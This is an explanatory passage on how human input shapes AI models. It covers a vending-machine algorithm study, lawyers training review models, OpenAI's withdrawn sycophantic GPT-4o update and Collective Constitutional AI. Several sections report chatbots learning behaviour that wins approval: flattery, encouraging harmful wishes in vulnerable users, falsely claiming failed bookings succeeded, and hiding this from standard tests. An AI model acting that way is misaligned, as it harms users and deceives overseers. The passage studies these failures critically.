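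### Drinks machines in Tokyo

One field experiment tested whether people follow an algorithm more when it uses their own input. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019; published in *Management Science* in 2021) gave workers at a vending machine business in the Tokyo area advice on which drinks to stock. The workers had incentives to increase sales, so they could lose out by ignoring good advice.

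Each week until the end of the season, the algorithm chose a selection of products for each machine, then used that week's sales to update its estimates. It had to experiment, because nobody can learn how well a new drink sells without stocking it. In simulations, it increased revenue.

To involve the workers, Kawaguchi asked them to predict the sales of new products and used their answers as the algorithm's starting values. A simple way to do this is to treat the starting value as if it were a few weeks of sales data:

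estimate = (k × starting value + total sales so far) / (k + weeks so far)

Here k is the number of weeks the starting value counts for. In an invented example, k is 4, and a new tea sells 24 bottles a week. The standard starting value is 20, while a worker predicts 40:

| Weeks of sales data | Estimate from the standard value | Estimate from the worker's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 32 |
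| 12 | 23 | 28 |

The worker has the most influence at the start, when she is deciding whether to follow the advice, and her influence fades as sales data come in. This design limits the damage from a bad forecast, although the company may stock too much tea for a few weeks.

On average, the workers were reluctant to follow the algorithm. Integrating their forecasts into it made them only slightly more willing, and the field experiment did not raise revenue, according to Kawaguchi's university in Hong Kong, HKUST (2023). An earlier summary, HKUST (2022), reports that workers gave the extra work as their main reason for ignoring the advice. Using their forecasts does not remove that work, because they still have to change the drinks in the machine.

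High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the advice when it did not use their forecasts, but more likely to follow it when it did. This is encouraging for employers, because the best workers probably have the most useful knowledge. Kawaguchi also found that workers with higher regret, more volatile sales and less delegated authority followed the algorithm more, and that using their forecasts made less difference to whether they followed it. In research on such algorithms, regret usually means the revenue lost by not making the best choices, which would fit the finding about high performers. Kawaguchi did not assign these differences between workers and machines at random, so something else about the workers may explain the results.

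Workers who adopted the algorithm used it mainly on machines with volatile sales and avoided using it on busy ones. Counting the machines where workers follow its advice could therefore overstate acceptance if they don't use it on the machines that matter most.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from being consulted. An algorithm that starts from a worker's forecast will tend to recommend products that she already expected to sell and might have stocked anyway. A further trial could separate this effect from that of being consulted by telling all workers that the algorithm uses their forecasts while using only half of the forecasts. In the laboratory, changing a model's input factors did not make participants more willing to use it, but they had no special knowledge to add, unlike workers who have filled the same machines for years.

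### Lawyers who train their own models

Some professionals train models as part of their job. Kira is a program for reviewing legal documents, for example when one company is about to buy another. For *Dancing with the AI Devil* (2020), Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues interviewed nine people who use Kira to train models. Five had a legal background and the others were experts in different fields. Three of the four authors worked for Kira Systems, which sells the program, and they recruited the participants from its customers.

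A user uploads documents and highlights examples of the passages she wants to find, such as a certain type of clause. The program trains a model to find similar passages and estimates its quality by cross-validation, holding back a fifth of the examples at a time, whereas CueFlik held back one. One screen shows the numbers of correct passages, false alarms and misses, along with precision, recall and the F1 score. Another lists the passages, including those where the model and the user disagree. The user can add, remove or change highlights and train again. The rounds are slower than in Crayons because the program does not immediately show the effect of each correction.

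The participants' teaching changed with experience. They often highlighted more text than a human colleague would need, so that the model had context, and learned over time when this made it pick out too much. They also broke complicated ideas into narrower ones that were easier to teach. One participant dealt with errors in scanned text by noting which passages the model recognised and which it missed. These notes showed what kinds of document to add to the training data, and this sort of work can make a model more robust.

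Participants said that a model with good scores might not work well on unfamiliar types of documents, whereas none of the non-experts in Yang and colleagues' study had worried about new data. The participants had used Kira for two years on average, so they had probably seen models fail on new contracts. Mikhail and colleagues interviewed only people who had kept using the training feature, so the study cannot show how many lawyers accept the work of training or whether training made them trust the program more.

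All the participants found the scores reassuring, but they had difficulty understanding exactly what some of them meant. They tended to read the scores as a measure of agreement between themselves and the program, which is largely correct, because the program tests the model against the user's own highlights. Suppose a model's labels match a user's on 80 of 100 passages. If she reviews the 20 disagreements and changes ten of her labels to match the model's, agreement rises to 90% without the model learning anything. Some of those changes will correct real oversights, but others may only copy the model's mistakes. One participant did treat the model as a judge of the highlighting, describing it as "telling me how good I was".

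Mikhail and colleagues warn that a system of this kind may lead people to pursue higher accuracy scores instead of a robust model. Checking examples by hand gave users some protection against this. People who seldom trained models stopped once a model was good enough, since they could catch the remaining errors later in their work. Some of the most active users loosened or tightened the model's criteria to see which passages it had narrowly missed or accepted. These practices do not prove that the models were robust. A stronger study would have tested the finished models on documents from other firms and compared them with models trained by the vendor's specialists.

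### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

Many more people influence a model by rating a chatbot's answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

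OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer explanation. In the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT, the reward for each response combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

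A reward with two signals shows how this can happen:

reward = w₁ × quality + w₂ × user approval

The w's are the weights of the two signals. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer:

| | Quality | User approval | Reward with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
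| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours candour with the first pair of weights and flattery with the second, although the answers and the users' opinions of them are the same. Developers could therefore produce a flattering model without wanting one, or even giving approval the larger weight.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company says each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI does not report testing the update without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

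OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. They included no test for sycophancy, and the other automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. This test had a control group, which most field evidence lacks, but it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval will naturally do well on these measures. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

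The company completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April the model's behaviour had led the company to change its standing instructions, and the next day the company began to restore the previous version. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results were good, and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It planned to give users more influence, including a choice of default personalities and a way to adjust a conversation through real-time feedback. Feedback that affects only one person's conversations would stop that person's taste for praise from changing everyone else's answers, but would not protect that person from sycophantic answers.

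### Why people can prefer a worse answer

People usually rate an answer right away, based on what they can see at the time. The owner of the poor business plan may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and lose her savings a year later. By then she is unlikely to change her rating, so it stays in the training data. She may not know enough to see what is wrong with the answer, which may be why she asked. Some people also prefer to hear that they are right.

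Ratings therefore measure a form of acceptance, and training on them can raise acceptance while making the model worse. The simulated robots that learned to collect praise instead of finding water had a similar fault, but their trainers could see them going round in circles, while ChatGPT's users had less evidence of a problem. Those users also did not take part in interactive machine learning in the full sense, because they could not see how the model changed in response to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and each rating was only one among many other people's.

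Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied this risk before the GPT-4o update. They used a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process. They did this in four settings:

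| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
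| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with up to 27 billion parameters.

It did not require most users to reward it. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The arithmetic is simple if each vulnerable user approves only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice:

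| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from 98 ordinary users | Approval from 2 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The targeted behaviour wins by just two points, but training will still favour it if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. A company that looked at average satisfaction would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, probably because the test questions rarely contained the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

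Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to prevent the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could have given its developers false confidence. Second, they had another language model remove conversations with harmful responses from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

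The experiment shows how training on bad feedback can affect a model, but not how often real people give such feedback. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they describe the risky-advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough to produce harmful behavior, which the 2% result supports. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found similar effects with real people in less serious situations. The GPT-4o update adds evidence from a product in public use, although OpenAI reported general flattery and did not say that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

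### Principles from a thousand Americans

People can help write the rules a model learns from, instead of rating its answers one at a time. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that tried this, run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project. The project builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. A principle usually takes the form "Choose the response that is more X". During training, a program compares pairs of responses against these principles, and the model learns to produce the kind that fits them better.

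The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot. The sample may have missed some of the people who would be hardest to win over.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training cannot meet, which left 275 statements.

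To choose among them, the researchers used a program that divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 90% of one group and half of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, which requires around 85% agreement in both groups if they agree equally. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the project as a step towards more democratic training, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection because the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one, but it does not protect a minority that is spread across both groups or too small to form its own.

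Huang and colleagues combined similar statements and reworded them as principles. They stopped at 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution, to keep the two comparable. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

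### How the public's model compared

The researchers trained one model with each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the random starting values. The results were close on most measures:

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
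| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores come from people's choices between two models' responses. A difference of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 22-point difference in harmlessness implies that raters preferred the standard model about 53% of the time, which is only a slight preference. That difference was barely significant, and the difference in helpfulness was not. One table in the paper labels the harmlessness score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but in the text a higher score is better.

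The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, including age. The test uses questions that the given information cannot answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. For example, a model might be told about a grandfather and his grandson and asked which of them is bad with computers. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principles on accessibility may explain this.

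On political questions, the model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of American opinion, across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. Following people's stated wishes can therefore make a model's answers less representative of their opinions.

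The comparison shows that about a thousand people can supply workable principles without making a model less able. It cannot show that reducing bias required public involvement, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles about impartiality and accessibility. It also did not test robustness. The ability tests used the same standard questions for both models and did not compare familiar with unfamiliar conditions.

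It is also uncertain how closely the model followed what people had asked for. Huang and colleagues found examples of answers that matched the public's principles, but they had no direct measure of adherence. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. It also cites Kundu and colleagues, who found that specific principles steer a model's finer behaviour better than a few general ones. Many of the public's principles were general, such as choosing the friendliest response, so people who agreed on the words may have had different behaviour in mind. Participants never saw how the model responded to their principles and had no second round to revise them.

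Huang and colleagues hoped the broad agreement would make groups less likely to reject the principles, and they cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people may accept the results of a fair process even when they disagree with them. They tested neither idea. The raters judged the models' answers, but nobody measured whether participants, or Americans who had only heard about the project, trusted the public's model more or would rather use it. The researchers call for more realistic tests of how taking part affects users.

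Such a test would need at least three groups using the same model for several months: people who had voted on its principles, people who had only learned that the public wrote them, and people who knew nothing about their origin. If the first two groups accepted the model equally, and more readily than the third, a company could gain that acceptance by consulting a thousand people and telling everyone else about it. If only the voters accepted it more readily, the method would be hard to extend to a product with hundreds of millions of users.
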